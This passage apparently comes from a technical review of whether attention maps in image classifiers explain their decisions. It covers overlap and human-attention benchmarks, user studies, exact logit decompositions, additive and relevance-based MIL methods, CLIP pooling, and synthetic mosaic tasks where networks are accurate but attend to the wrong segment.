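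On the 200 bird species in CUB, the error rate was 34.64 percent with VGG and 26.80 percent with attention. In the example maps, layer 10 highlights eyes and beaks, and layer 13 highlights plumage and feet. A birdwatcher would check the same parts, so the maps are plausible. But the photographs were already cropped to the birds, so there was little else to highlight.

To test transfer, the researchers trained networks on CIFAR, froze them, and used their features to train a linear classifier on other datasets. After training on CIFAR-100, the accuracies in percent were:

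| Dataset | VGG | VGG-att3 | ResNet | ResNet with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 54.2 | 75.4 | 73.6 | 79.2 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 25.6 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 46.2 |
| Event-8 (sports) | 57.1 | 82.1 | 75.1 | 83.7 |
| Action-40 (human actions) | 17.6 | 31.0 | 28.7 | 31.5 |
| Scene-67 (indoor scenes) | 16.7 | 33.7 | 29.9 | 34.3 |

Attention helped in every row, even for the ResNet, which had lost accuracy on CIFAR itself. Jetley and colleagues suggest the gains come from highlighting the object and suppressing background clutter. That can't be the whole explanation, because VGG's accuracy doubled on Scene-67, where the categories are places such as bars and the network has to recognise the surroundings. For the attention networks, the linear classifier also received descriptors joined from two or three layers, and this may have helped as much as the weighting did.

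They also attacked the bird networks with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel value by the same small amount in the direction that most harms the prediction. At the smallest shift, the attention network held up slightly better, with 53.8 percent of its answers changed against 58.6 percent of VGG's. This advantage had disappeared at four times that shift (90.0 and 89.9 percent), and at sixteen times the attention network did slightly worse (97.6 against 96.5 percent).

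These results show that the module can help a network learn useful features, but they don't measure whether its maps match objects or help people.

### Overlap with objects

For the overlap test, Jetley and colleagues used Object Discovery, a set of 300 photographs of airplanes, cars and horses. They turned each attention map into a mask and compared it with the object's true outline using the Jaccard score, which is the area inside both divided by the area inside at least one. If a mask and an outline each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the score is 50/150, or 33 percent.

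The table compares networks trained on CIFAR-10 with two saliency methods from 2013, which pick out conspicuous regions of an image without using the classifier:

| Method | Airplane | Car | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM on VGG | 10.1 | 19.8 | 29.6 |
| VGG-att2 | 35.0 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| VGG-att3 | 48.1 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| ResNet with attention | 41.0 | 63.1 | 36.8 |
| Markov-chain saliency | 37.2 | 55.2 | 47.0 |
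| Boolean-map saliency | 51.8 | 46.6 | 39.5 |

VGG-att3 beat CAM by a wide margin in all three categories, but VGG-att2 did no better than CAM on horses. One of the older methods beat all of these on airplanes, and the other did on horses. The highest scores, 58.7, 69.2 and 53.6, came from methods that process a whole group of photographs together.

On the saliency scores, a method that uses no information from the network can match or beat the network's own attention map. A high overlap therefore shows that a map is plausible and could be useful for outlining objects, but it is not evidence of what the network used. SimPool's box scores have the same limitation.

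More accurate networks also did not always have higher overlap scores. On CIFAR-10, VGG-att2 had an error rate of 5.23 percent and VGG-att3 had 6.34 percent, but VGG-att2's overlap score for cars was less than half as high. The ResNet had the best car score of the networks in the table, even though attention had made it less accurate.

### A leaf on a plain background

In *Interpretable Plant Leaf Disease Detection Using Attention-Enhanced CNN*, Singh, Sharma and Dey (2025) add CBAM after each of the five stages of a VGG network that diagnoses leaf diseases, and they call the result inherently interpretable. To validate this, they show CBAM maps for grape leaves with black rot, esca, leaf blight and no disease, next to Grad-CAM and other post-hoc maps. From the appearance of the CBAM maps alone, they conclude that the module improves focus, interpretability and diagnostic accuracy. The healthy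 leaf, however, has no symptom to compare its map with. They leave evaluation with people to future work.

The grape photographs come from PlantVillage, which contains about 54,000 pictures of single leaves on plain grey or black backgrounds, in 38 classes. The CBAM network was 98.7 percent accurate on this dataset. However, a classifier can often identify the class from the background alone. In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) trained a standard classifier on only eight background pixels from each photograph, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. It was 49.0 percent accurate, compared with 2.6 percent for guessing. The same procedure on handwritten digits gave 11.7 percent, close to the 10 percent expected by chance.

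The likely reason is that photographers captured different classes under different conditions, such as lighting. A network could learn those conditions instead of the disease. A good map might reveal this if the network used the background, but the conditions affect the leaf too. When Noyan trained classifiers on a single number, the blur of the image, accuracy was 10.8 percent using the background's blur and 10.0 percent using the leaf's. A map could therefore highlight only the leaf while the network relied partly on the conditions of the photograph.

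A map centred on the leaf therefore can't rule out such cues, though none of this proves that the CBAM network used them. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (2026) proposes evaluating classifiers on the original photographs, the leaves alone and the backgrounds alone. This would expose a network that depends on the background, but it could miss cues that are also present on the leaf.

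### Comparing maps with human attention

Another way to judge a map is to compare it with the regions people use for the same task. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) makes this comparison for networks that answer questions about photographs. Online workers received a blurred photograph, a question and its answer, and sharpened only the regions someone else would need to answer the question. Other people then reached 78.7 percent accuracy with the partly sharpened images, close to the 80.0 percent reached with the originals.

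Das and colleagues reduced the human and network maps to 14-by-14 grids, ranked the cells by weight and correlated the rankings. Using ranks removes the effect of the softmax temperature. The average correlations with the human maps were:

| Map | All images | Human maps without a centre bias |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps of two networks | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Saliency model that ignores the question | 0.50 | −0.06 |
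| Another person's map | 0.62 | not reported |

A map with the same bright centre for every photograph had a correlation of 0.46 with the human maps, higher than either network's, because the important regions tend to be near the middle. The second column therefore leaves out human maps that correlated positively with this central map. On the remaining maps, the networks' agreement with people was close to zero, but it was still higher than the saliency model's, which Das and colleagues reasonably find promising.

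Centre bias also affects newer models. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) tested four networks trained to predict human attention and found that distance from the image centre was the main influence on their maps. Any comparison with human attention therefore needs a centre-weighted map as a baseline.

Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, collected human maps on a much larger scale through an online game. Players painted the parts of a photograph that were most informative for recognising its category, while a neural network tried to recognise the object from those parts alone. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps. In a separate test, people were shown photographs briefly, and their accuracy at recognising animals reached its maximum once the most important 6 percent of pixels were visible, which suggests that the players had picked useful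 regions.

The researchers then built an attention module that combines channel gates like those of SE with a spatial map, and trained it with and without the human maps. They measured how much of the variation in human maps the network's features explained, on a scale where 100 is the average agreement between people:

| Network | Error rate | Human maps explained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 43.6 |
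| ResNet-50 with SE | 66.2% | 64.4 |
| New module, labels only | 53.9% | 64.2 |
| New module, labels and human maps | 49.3% | 88.6 |

The error rates are high because these networks were trained on only about 300,000 images. SE made the features more similar to the human maps but made the network less accurate. The new module improved both similarity and accuracy, and training with human maps improved both further.

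On more than 2,000 photographs from another dataset, the attention maps from the module trained on labels alone had an overlap of 0.03 with the object outlines, measured by the same ratio as the Jaccard score. Yet this module had reduced the error rate by almost ten points, so an attention module can help a classifier even when its map barely matches the objects.

Adding human maps to the training raised the overlap to 0.26. The resulting maps usually covered either one important feature or the whole object, and Linsley and colleagues describe them as more interpretable. They are more plausible, but the training rewarded the module for matching human maps, so agreement with people is no longer independent evidence. The maps also omit the signs of the gates. Each gate in this module lies between −1 and 1, so it can reverse the sign of a feature, but the displayed map combines only the sizes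 of the gates at each location. A location whose features the module keeps can therefore look as bright as one whose features it reverses.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared post-hoc Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50 with eye-tracking recordings of where people looked. The average correlation was 0.74 for birds, 0.68 for faces showing emotions and 0.15 for chest X-rays. Despite the fairly high correlation for faces, people looked mainly at the nose and around the eyes, whereas the Grad-CAM maps emphasised the mouth and cheeks. On a coarse grid, two maps of the same face can correlate well and still suggest different explanations.

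More human-like maps didn't necessarily come with better predictions. When Stefani and colleagues froze most of a transformer during training on X-rays, one measure of similarity to human gaze rose from 0.48 to 0.65, while accuracy fell from 81.3 to 73.8 percent. The correlation with human gaze, another measure of similarity, fell from 0.16 to −0.04. Whether a map matches human attention can therefore depend on the measure used.

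### Do heat maps help people?

A map could be useful even if it differs from human attention, for example by helping someone predict when a classifier will be wrong. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this using a VGG network that identifies bird species and 180 people from a university's psychology participant pool, none of whom had a background in computer vision. One group saw only images and predictions. Five other groups also saw heat maps, including CAM and Grad-CAM, and three also saw other kinds of explanation.

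After this introduction, the participants judged whether the network would classify further images correctly. "Justified positive trust" was the share of the network's correct answers that a participant expected to be correct, and "justified negative trust" was the share of its errors that a participant expected. Reliance combined the two, which is sensible because a participant who always trusted the network would score well on the first but badly on the second.

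Neither trust nor reliance differed significantly between the heat-map groups and the group without explanations. Two of the other methods did significantly better than the heat maps. One expresses a prediction in terms of concepts such as stripes, and the other describes what change to the image would have led to a different answer. Participants rated the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 out of 9 for usefulness, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the three other methods.

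The title claims more than the experiment can support. All five heat maps were post-hoc, so the study didn't test the weights of a trained attention module. Each group also had only about 20 people, and Akula and Zhu give no figures for trust, so the study may have missed a small effect. Still, its result fits the wider literature. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that some reported benefits, more found no effect, and worse performance was not uncommon. The maps also led people to assume that the AI was right, even when its prediction was wrong or uncertain.

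An experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that a plausible map can do harm. Some participants learned about a classifier with explanations, some without, and some with a saliency map that depended only on the image. The last group predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than the group that saw no explanations. The same general kind of map scored well on Object Discovery, where it outlined objects without any information about the network.

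The evidence from doctors is mixed. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heat maps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations based on examples or concepts had better support, improving both opinions and objective measures in several studies. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest satisfaction score of the techniques tested. One complained that the map shows where the AI is looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Others wanted attention on the transitional areas between structures, where surgery is most dangerous, instead of on the most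 obvious boundaries.

Heat maps might still work as a warning sign. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* examined four algorithms that diagnose bowel growths called polyps from endoscopic images. All four were more accurate when more of the heat map covered the polyp. So a doctor could reasonably be more sceptical of a diagnosis when the map lies elsewhere. This can work even if the map doesn't explain the decision, because it needs only a correlation between the map's position and accuracy. But someone would have to check that correlation for each new algorithm.

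Members of the public may find it hard to make such judgements. In a preregistered study, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK assessed an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. The researchers varied the introduction to the system and compared people's trust with the AI's performance. Judgements did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Only one introduction reliably affected calibration, and only for judgements of individual cases. It included a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change both the prediction and the map. Since every participant saw saliency maps, the study can't show how much the maps helped or misled people.

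## Does a high weight mean a large contribution to the decision?

An attention map doesn't show how the classifier uses each local feature, so a location that gets most of the attention can contribute less to a logit than one that gets little. If a single linear layer follows the pooling, as in the networks of Jetley and colleagues, the exact contributions are easy to compute.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

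Take one class with weight vector w and bias b, and put the definition of g_a into the formula for its logit y:

y = b + w · Σ_i a_i l_i = b + Σ_i a_i v_i, with v_i = w · l_i

Location i contributes a_i v_i, its attention weight times its evidence. If every weight is 1/n, a map of these products is the CAM map up to a constant factor. The attention map shows only a_i, so it omits both the size and the sign of the evidence.

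The four-location example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a class has the weight vector (0.25, 4) and no bias:

| Location | l_i | Weight a_i | Evidence v_i | Contribution a_i v_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.22 | 4 | 0.90 |
| 3 | (0.4, −0.4) | 0.08 | −1.5 | −0.12 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Before rounding, the contributions add up to a logit of 1.08. Location 1 has 61 percent of the attention but contributes 28 percent of the logit, while location 2 has 22 percent of the attention and contributes 83 percent of the logit. Locations 3 and 4 have the same colour on the map, although one lowers the logit and the other adds nothing.

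Evidence depends on the length of the local feature and on its direction relative to w. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) pointed out that in transformers, a longer vector adds more to the sum at the same weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that in the language model GPT-2, vectors with low attention weights can be much longer than the others. A vector of length 20 with a weight of 0.1 adds twice as much as a vector of length 1 with a weight of 1. This mismatch is probably milder with Jetley and colleagues' dot product, because a long feature that points roughly the same way as g also gets a high score. In the example, the mismatch comes from direction, since w has only a small entry for the channel that is active at location 1.

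*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026), also on language models, multiplies the attention weight by the vector's relative length and by how well the vector's direction matches the output of the attention layer. The results sum to one and can be negative. In tests of four language models, removing tokens (words or parts of words) showed that raw attention weights were the worst of four measures at identifying the important ones. Taking length into account helped, and adding direction helped further.

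Their measure describes contributions to the pooled vector, which can differ from contributions to a class. In the example, it attributes about 95 percent of the pooled vector to location 1 and about 3 percent to location 2. These figures and the 83 percent above are all correct, but only the calculation with w explains the logit.

### From one logit to the decision

An attention map with a single set of weights is the same for every class, but each location's contribution depends on the class. For example, a second class with the weight vector (1, 0) has evidence of 2, 0, 0.4 and 0 at the four locations, so the contributions are 1.22, 0, 0.03 and 0. Location 1 accounts for nearly all of this class's logit of 1.25.

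The network would choose this second class by a margin of 0.17. Subtracting the first class's contributions from the second's gives differences of 0.92, −0.90, 0.16 and 0 at the four locations. Locations 1 and 2 almost cancel, so location 3 accounts for most of the margin even though it has only 8 percent of the attention.

A location can also add a lot to a logit without affecting the decision. If its evidence is 5 for every class, it raises all the logits equally and the probabilities stay the same. An explanation of why the network chose one class over another should therefore use the difference between a location's contributions to the two classes' logits.

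### Removing a location

Contributions describe how the existing logit is made up. They don't tell what the logit would be without a given location, because the softmax would give that location's weight to the others. If location i drops out and the remaining scores stay the same, every other weight a_j becomes a_j/(1 − a_i). With no bias, the new logit is

y′ = (y − a_i v_i) / (1 − a_i)

and subtracting y gives the change:

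y′ − y = a_i (y − v_i) / (1 − a_i)

Removing a location therefore lowers the logit only if its evidence is above the weighted average, the same condition that decides whether a higher score would help. (With a bias, y in these two formulas stands for the logit without it.)

| Location removed | Contribution | New logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.99 | +0.91 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.23 | −0.85 |
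| 3 | −0.12 | 1.31 | +0.23 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.18 | +0.10 |

Location 1 makes a positive contribution, yet removing it nearly doubles the logit, because its evidence of 0.5 is below the average of 1.08 and it takes up weight that would otherwise go mostly to location 2. If the other weights stayed fixed, deleting location 1's term from the sum would instead lower the logit by 0.31, to 0.77. The empty location 4 also lowers the logit slightly by taking up weight.

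So whether location 1 supports the class depends on what "support" means. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "causal validity" for whether changing a highlighted region changes the prediction. Location 1 matters a great deal by that standard, but its effect is in the opposite direction from its contribution. Anyone who publishes a contribution map should state which of the two quantities it shows.

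The removal formula also avoids an arbitrary choice about whether to include the bias b in each location's contribution. Because the weights sum to one, adding b to each v_i instead of adding it once to the weighted sum leaves the logit unchanged, but it can reverse the sign of a contribution. The removal effect stays the same because the evidence and the average both shift by b.

### What a weight near zero shows

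If a location has a weight close to zero, its local feature made almost no direct contribution to any class's logit through that weighted sum, unless the feature vector has an extremely large norm. This conclusion is useful, but much narrower than saying that the network ignored that part of the image.

Pixels at a location with no attention weight can still affect the classifier's output through neighbouring local features. In the small network with the cat photograph, a pixel away from the edge can influence 16 to 25 of the 64 local features. At layer 13 of the modified VGG, where the receptive field is wider than the image, almost every local feature can depend on any given pixel.

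In a network with several attention layers, a location with a low weight at layer 13 may have a high weight at layer 7 and can affect the decision through that layer. When one linear classifier receives the joined descriptors, the logit is still the sum of the contributions from all layers, so a researcher can calculate each layer's share. If each layer has its own classifier and the network averages their probabilities, the decomposition is exact only for each layer's own logit.

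With a dot-product score, a region can also affect the decision through the global descriptor g. In the example, changing g from (1, 1) to (0, 2), as before, raises the first class's logit from 1.08 to 2.99, although all four local features stay the same. A region with no attention weight could cause such a change if it influenced g. This cannot happen with the parametrised score, because g cancels.

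A near-zero weight also applies only to what is at that location in the current image. A patch of healthy tissue may have no weight, but a tumour in the same place might receive most of the attention. The network's answer of "healthy" then depends on there being no tumour there, and the map can't show that dependence.

The classifier after the pooling may also be nonlinear. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) warns that patches with low attention can then contribute substantially. Suppose the output is 10 × max(0, z − 1), where z is one channel of the attended descriptor and equals 1.05. A patch with a weight of 0.05 and an activity of 1 supplies only 0.05 of z, but without it the output would fall from 0.5 to zero. The warning applies less to patches with weights of almost exactly zero, which would still have little effect unless the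 classifier were extremely steep.

### Additive MIL

When the classifier is nonlinear, a logit also generally can't be divided exactly among the patches. If the output is max(0, z − 1) and two patches each add 0.8 to z, the output is 0.6 with both patches and 0 with either one alone. *Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) lists such interactions among four reasons why attention maps of tissue slides can mislead. The others are that attended patches may be needed only for comparison, that the weights don't show which class a patch affects, and that they don't show whether it counts for or against that class. For example, harmless tissue that resembles cancer may get a high weight because it is strong evidence against cancer.

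Their remedy is to change the order of two operations. A standard MIL network adds up the weighted features and passes the sum through a small network ψ. An additive one passes each weighted feature through ψ separately and then adds up the results:

standard: y = ψ(Σ_i a_i l_i)

additive: y = Σ_i ψ(a_i l_i)

Each patch now has a signed score for every class, and these scores sum exactly to the logits. If ψ is linear, the two versions are the same apart from the bias. The networks of Jetley and colleagues are therefore already additive at the pooling step, and their contribution maps can be computed without retraining.

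The change did not make the networks less accurate overall. For attention MIL, the AUC for detecting breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes rose from 0.750 to 0.846. The AUC barely changed for lung cancer subtypes (0.946 to 0.941) and kidney cancer subtypes (0.978 to 0.983). Javed and colleagues suggest that the constraint reduces overfitting. However, they report no error bars, and the lymph node test set contained only 129 slides, so some of the large gain could be due to chance.

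They also compared two maps from the same additive network with a pathologist's outlines of the cancer. The contribution map scored 0.42 and the attention map 0.36 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision with the share of cancer found. The contribution map is therefore somewhat more plausible. Its faithfulness comes from the formula and doesn't depend on agreement with the pathologist.

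Contribution maps helped explain why a network misclassified a kidney slide. The attention map highlighted part of an adrenal gland but couldn't show how that region affected the prediction. The contribution maps showed that the gland counted as evidence for the wrong cancer subtype, while other parts of the slide counted as evidence for the right one. A developer could then work on a specific problem, such as the rarity of adrenal tissue in the training data.

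Javed and colleagues also prove that their patch scores are proportional to Shapley values. A patch's Shapley value is the effect of adding it to a set of patches, averaged over every order in which the patches can be added. The result requires the attention weights to stay fixed as the set changes. If the softmax recalculates them for each subset, and an empty set has a logit of zero, location 1 in the worked example has a Shapley value of about −0.30, while its contribution is +0.31. The additive split is still exact, but it doesn't include each patch's effect on the other patches' weights.

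### Signed evidence without changing the network

In *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) object that additive networks can't represent interactions between patches at the classification stage. They tested this with sets of handwritten digits. In one task, 4, 6 and 8 were positive digits and 5, 7 and 9 were negative, and the network had to decide whether a set contained more distinct positive digits than negative ones. The AUC was 0.97 for ordinary attention MIL and 0.89 for additive MIL. When the label depended on whether the set contained certain pairs of consecutive digits, the AUCs were 0.88 and 0.77. Javed and colleagues had found no practical example of such a drop in performance, so it probably depends on the task.

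The digit tasks also test explanations directly, because the researchers know which digits support each answer. In the task with positive and negative digits, attention weights scored 0.45 at separating supporting digits from opposing ones, barely above the 0.42 of random numbers. This is expected, because the network has to take both kinds into account and the weights have no sign to tell them apart.

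Hense and colleagues instead adapt layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a logit and divides it among the inputs layer by layer. Their method, xMIL-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and divides each channel of the descriptor in proportion to what each patch put into it. For a linear classifier without a bias, channel k of the descriptor starts with relevance w[k] g_a[k]. Patch i receives the fraction a_i l_i[k] / g_a[k] of this, and adding up over the channels gives

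Σ_k w[k] a_i l_i[k] = a_i v_i

So at the pooling step, xMIL-LRP gives exactly the contribution derived above. It can also continue through nonlinear layers, where the result depends on the rules chosen for dividing relevance. On the positive and negative digits it scored 0.91, close to the 0.93 of integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. However, xMIL-LRP leaves out a patch's influence on the other weights, as the contribution formula does.

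A slide of a head and neck tumour shows why the signs matter. The network wrongly classified the tumour as negative for human papillomavirus (HPV). The xMIL-LRP map showed evidence for infection at the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist found a higher density of immune cells at the border, which is a known though not universal indicator of HPV. The attention map did not separate the two regions, so it couldn't explain the error.

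*Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense et al., 2026) compared six explanation methods on ten tissue datasets and found attention maps unfaithful in almost all cases. Layer-wise relevance propagation was among the three best methods, as was a much simpler one called Single, which runs the network on one patch at a time. With softmax pooling, a lone patch always has a weight of 1, so for a linear classifier its logit is v_i plus the bias. Single therefore measures the patch's evidence and omits the attention weight, which is all that an attention map shows.

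### When the evidence favours the background

CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, provides a large-scale example of evidence in unexpected places. One network turns an image into a vector, and the other does the same for a text. CLIP classifies a photograph by picking the class name whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. Some versions use a ResNet for the images, with attention pooling instead of the final average pooling.

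In *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared the text vector with the feature at each location and mapped the similarities. The background was usually more similar to the name of the object than the object itself was. They measured this by subtracting the background's average score from the object's, on a scale from −100 to 100. Over three datasets, the difference averaged −23.9 for CLIP's ResNet-50 and −21.7 for its ResNet-101. Transformer versions had similar scores.

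These maps resemble maps of the evidence v_i, not of the attention weights, except that normalisation removes the length of each feature. A background location with high similarity may contribute little if its feature is short or its attention weight is low, so the maps don't prove that CLIP recognises objects mainly from their backgrounds.

Li and colleagues traced the problem to pooling. They froze a transformer version of CLIP and trained new linear layers on top with different kinds of pooling. The score was −13.9 with attention pooling, −4.1 with average pooling and 16.7 with max pooling. They argue that averaging mixes features from the object and the background, so training can match the text to features in the wrong place. Max pooling avoids this mixing because it takes each channel's value from a single location.

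The experiment supports a link between pooling and the location of the evidence, but the repaired map is a weaker explanation of CLIP because it comes from the newly trained layers, while the original layers still make the predictions. Inverting the original map also helped, raising its overlap with the objects from 18.4 to 36.1 percent for one transformer. Both changes make the map more plausible, but neither shows what the original network used.

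The same group later revised its explanation in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), attributing the reversed maps to attention layers that link unrelated regions of the image. They also found that an empty text produced much the same noisy spots as real class names, which suggests that many spots have nothing to do with the class. Their new method needs no training, but it changes how the attention layers compute their output when drawing the map. Because the group's explanation has changed, the cause is less certain than the observation that the maps favour the background.

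### Splitting CLIP's attention pooling

Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, split the output of CLIP's ResNet without changing the network. Its pooling layer has many attention heads, each with its own attention weights a_i^h and its own matrix W^h for transforming the features. The image vector is

Σ_h Σ_i a_i^h l_i W^h = Σ_k Σ_h Σ_i a_i^h l_i[k] W^h[k]

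where k is a channel, which they call a neuron, and W^h[k] is the row of the matrix for that channel. Comparing any of these terms with a text vector gives its contribution to that class. To get a location's total contribution, one has to apply each head's matrix before adding up. Averaging the attention maps of all the heads would leave out this step.

The network has about 147,000 neuron-head pairs and classified 70.7 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing each pair's contribution with its best approximation along a single direction left accuracy at 70.7 percent. The formula implies this, because the row W^h[k] is the same for every image and only the number multiplying it changes. A neuron acts through all the heads at once, and restricting each neuron to a single direction reduced accuracy to 66.9 percent.

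A more informative result is that keeping the most important 20 percent of neuron-head pairs and replacing the rest with their average values lowered accuracy by only about 5 percent. Some pairs also responded to more specific things than their neurons did. For example, one neuron responded to butterflies in general, while its pairing with one head responded most to clothing with butterflies on it.

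Bu and Gandelsman then used the pairs to outline objects by class. For each class name, they chose the 20,000 pairs that matched it best. For each pair, they multiplied the neuron's activity map by a map of how well the head's contribution at each location matched the class name, then added up the products. The average overlap with the true outlines was 26.2 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for the best earlier method they tested on the same ResNet. Neuron maps alone reached 16.5 percent and head maps alone 24.7 percent, so most of the localisation came from the head maps, which already combine attention weights with evidence for the class.

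The raw attention weights have two further problems in this network. The query is the average of all the local features, and the pooling layer includes this average as an extra item in the weighted sum. A location with no weight of its own can therefore still contribute through the average. The last cell of the grid is also an attention sink, meaning that it gets a very high weight in every image. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that attention sinks in language models contribute little despite their high weights. The same may be true here, but Bu and Gandelsman report only the sink's weight.

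The decomposition covers only the final layer, because the earlier layers of a ResNet are nonlinear and don't add up in this way. Many of the pairs still respond to several unrelated things, so knowing which pair contributed doesn't always show what the network recognised.

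## Can a network be accurate while its attention points to the wrong place?

Researchers can judge whether a network attended to the right place only if a single, known region of the image determines the label. That region is rarely known for photographs, so Pandey and colleagues built an artificial task in which it is. Three of their attention networks classified every example correctly but gave the highest weight to an irrelevant part of the input in about 30% of cases.

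### One relevant segment

Each input in the task is a mosaic of m segments. One of them, the foreground segment, belongs to one of k classes and fixes the label of the whole mosaic. The others are background segments, which have nothing to do with the label. The training data contain the mosaics and their labels but not the position of the foreground segment. (In multiple instance learning, by contrast, the usual question is whether a set contains any relevant item at all.)

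A focus network f scores each segment x_i separately, and a softmax turns the scores into weights a_i. A classification network h then receives the weighted average:

class scores = h(Σ_i a_i x_i)

This closely resembles the parametrised module of Jetley and colleagues, in which only the score u · l_i matters once the global descriptor cancels.

FT ("focus true") is the share of mosaics in which the foreground segment scores higher than every background segment. With nine segments, random scores would give an FT of 11 percent.

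### Correct answers with the wrong focus

Pandey and colleagues first constructed three small datasets, each with 200 training mosaics of nine segments and two numbers per segment. The network reached 100 percent accuracy with an FT of about 70 percent on all three, but for different reasons. The sketches below simplify these datasets by setting all eight background segments to (0, 0) and writing a foreground segment as (p, q).

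A network can treat one class as background and recognise it by its absence. Suppose the focus score is p + q:

| Class | Foreground segment | Focus score | Foreground weight | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.87 | (3.49, 0) |
| B | (0, 4) | 4 | 0.87 | (0, 3.49) |
| C | (−4, 2) | −2 | 0.02 | (−0.07, 0.03) |

A classifier with the class scores p, q and 1 labels all three averages correctly. For class C, the average is almost pure background, so the classifier predicts C whenever the average contains almost no foreground. The attention map for every C mosaic highlights eight segments that contain no information about the label. The focus score p + 3q would be better because it would rank the foreground first for all three classes. The original dataset also had a perfect solution that training failed to find.

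A wrong focus and a wrong classifier can also compensate for each other. Suppose the foreground segments of A, B and C are (4, −4), (0, 6) and (−4, −6), and the focus score is 2p + q. The scores are 4, 6 and −14, so the focus again fails for C. This time no linear score can rank all three classes above the background, because the background lies inside their triangle. The weighted averages are (3.49, −3.49), (0, 5.88) and practically (0, 0), and the class scores −q, q and 2 label them correctly. But the classifier would label C's foreground segment by itself as A, so correcting the focus without retraining the classifier would make the network less accurate.

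Finally, the classifier can be accurate before the focus network has learned anything. If two classes have the foreground segments (9, 0) and (0, 9), equal weights give the averages (1, 0) and (0, 1). A classifier that multiplies these by 10 gives the correct class a probability of 0.99995. The loss is then almost zero, so training does little to improve the focus. In the original version, which had six classes and a more flexible classifier, the focus network gave more weight to background segments for three of the classes, although ranking the segments by one of their two entries would have been enough to identify the foreground.

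In these examples, the errors occur in particular classes rather than in random mosaics, so someone who checked the maps only for classes A and B would find nothing wrong.

### Mosaics of photographs

Pandey and colleagues then built mosaics from nine CIFAR-10 photographs each. The foreground was a car, a plane or a bird, and the background photographs came from the other seven categories. They trained convolutional networks on 30,000 mosaics and tested them on another 10,000. In one set of experiments, the classifier received a weighted average of the raw pixels, which blends nine photographs into one. In the other, it received a weighted average of features from the sixth layer of the focus network, which is closer to how attention modules normally work. The table shows averages over three runs, in percent:

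| Weighting | Pixels: accuracy | Pixels: FT | Sixth layer: accuracy | Sixth layer: FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.04 | 79.77 | 95.12 | 86.21 |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.76 | 79.97 | 95.39 | 83.64 |
| Sparsemax | 95.80 | 91.43 | 94.23 | 85.54 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.17 | 91.07 | 95.07 | 91.34 |
| Hard attention | 92.13 | 87.63 | 74.45 | 86.50 |

When the networks averaged pixels, softmax and sparsemax differed by less than one point in accuracy but by almost 12 points in FT. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer the network with the better maps. Averaging at the later layer raised softmax's FT by about six points but lowered sparsemax's by about the same amount, so neither choice is best in general. For hard attention, averaging at the later layer barely changed FT but lowered accuracy by nearly 18 points.

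Sharper attention maps were not reliably more correct. In preliminary experiments, accurate networks with the wrong focus usually had spread-out attention weights, so Pandey and colleagues tried penalizing entropy during training. With pixel averaging, the penalty reduced average entropy from 1.03 to 0.81 but left FT practically unchanged. Spherical softmax reached an FT above 91 percent with an entropy of 1.06, slightly higher than ordinary softmax's.

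In a larger version of the two-number task, with 3,000 training mosaics, averaging at a later layer raised the FT of softmax from 77.8 to 87.0 percent. Hard attention had an accuracy of 97.3 percent but an FT of 12.1 percent, barely above chance. These figures do not fit the procedure the paper describes, in which the classifier receives only the top-scoring segment. Background segments are independent of the label, so with three equally likely classes they could add at most 33 points of accuracy to the 12 from correctly focused cases. Either one figure is wrong or the test used a different procedure, so this result is poor evidence against hard attention.

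### Why the focus stops improving

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023) studied how a classifier's early success removes the training signal that would improve the focus network. They fixed the weight of the foreground segment at various values and trained only the classifier. Under soft attention, the loss eventually approached zero even when the foreground's weight was well below its maximum, and raising that weight further then barely reduced the loss.

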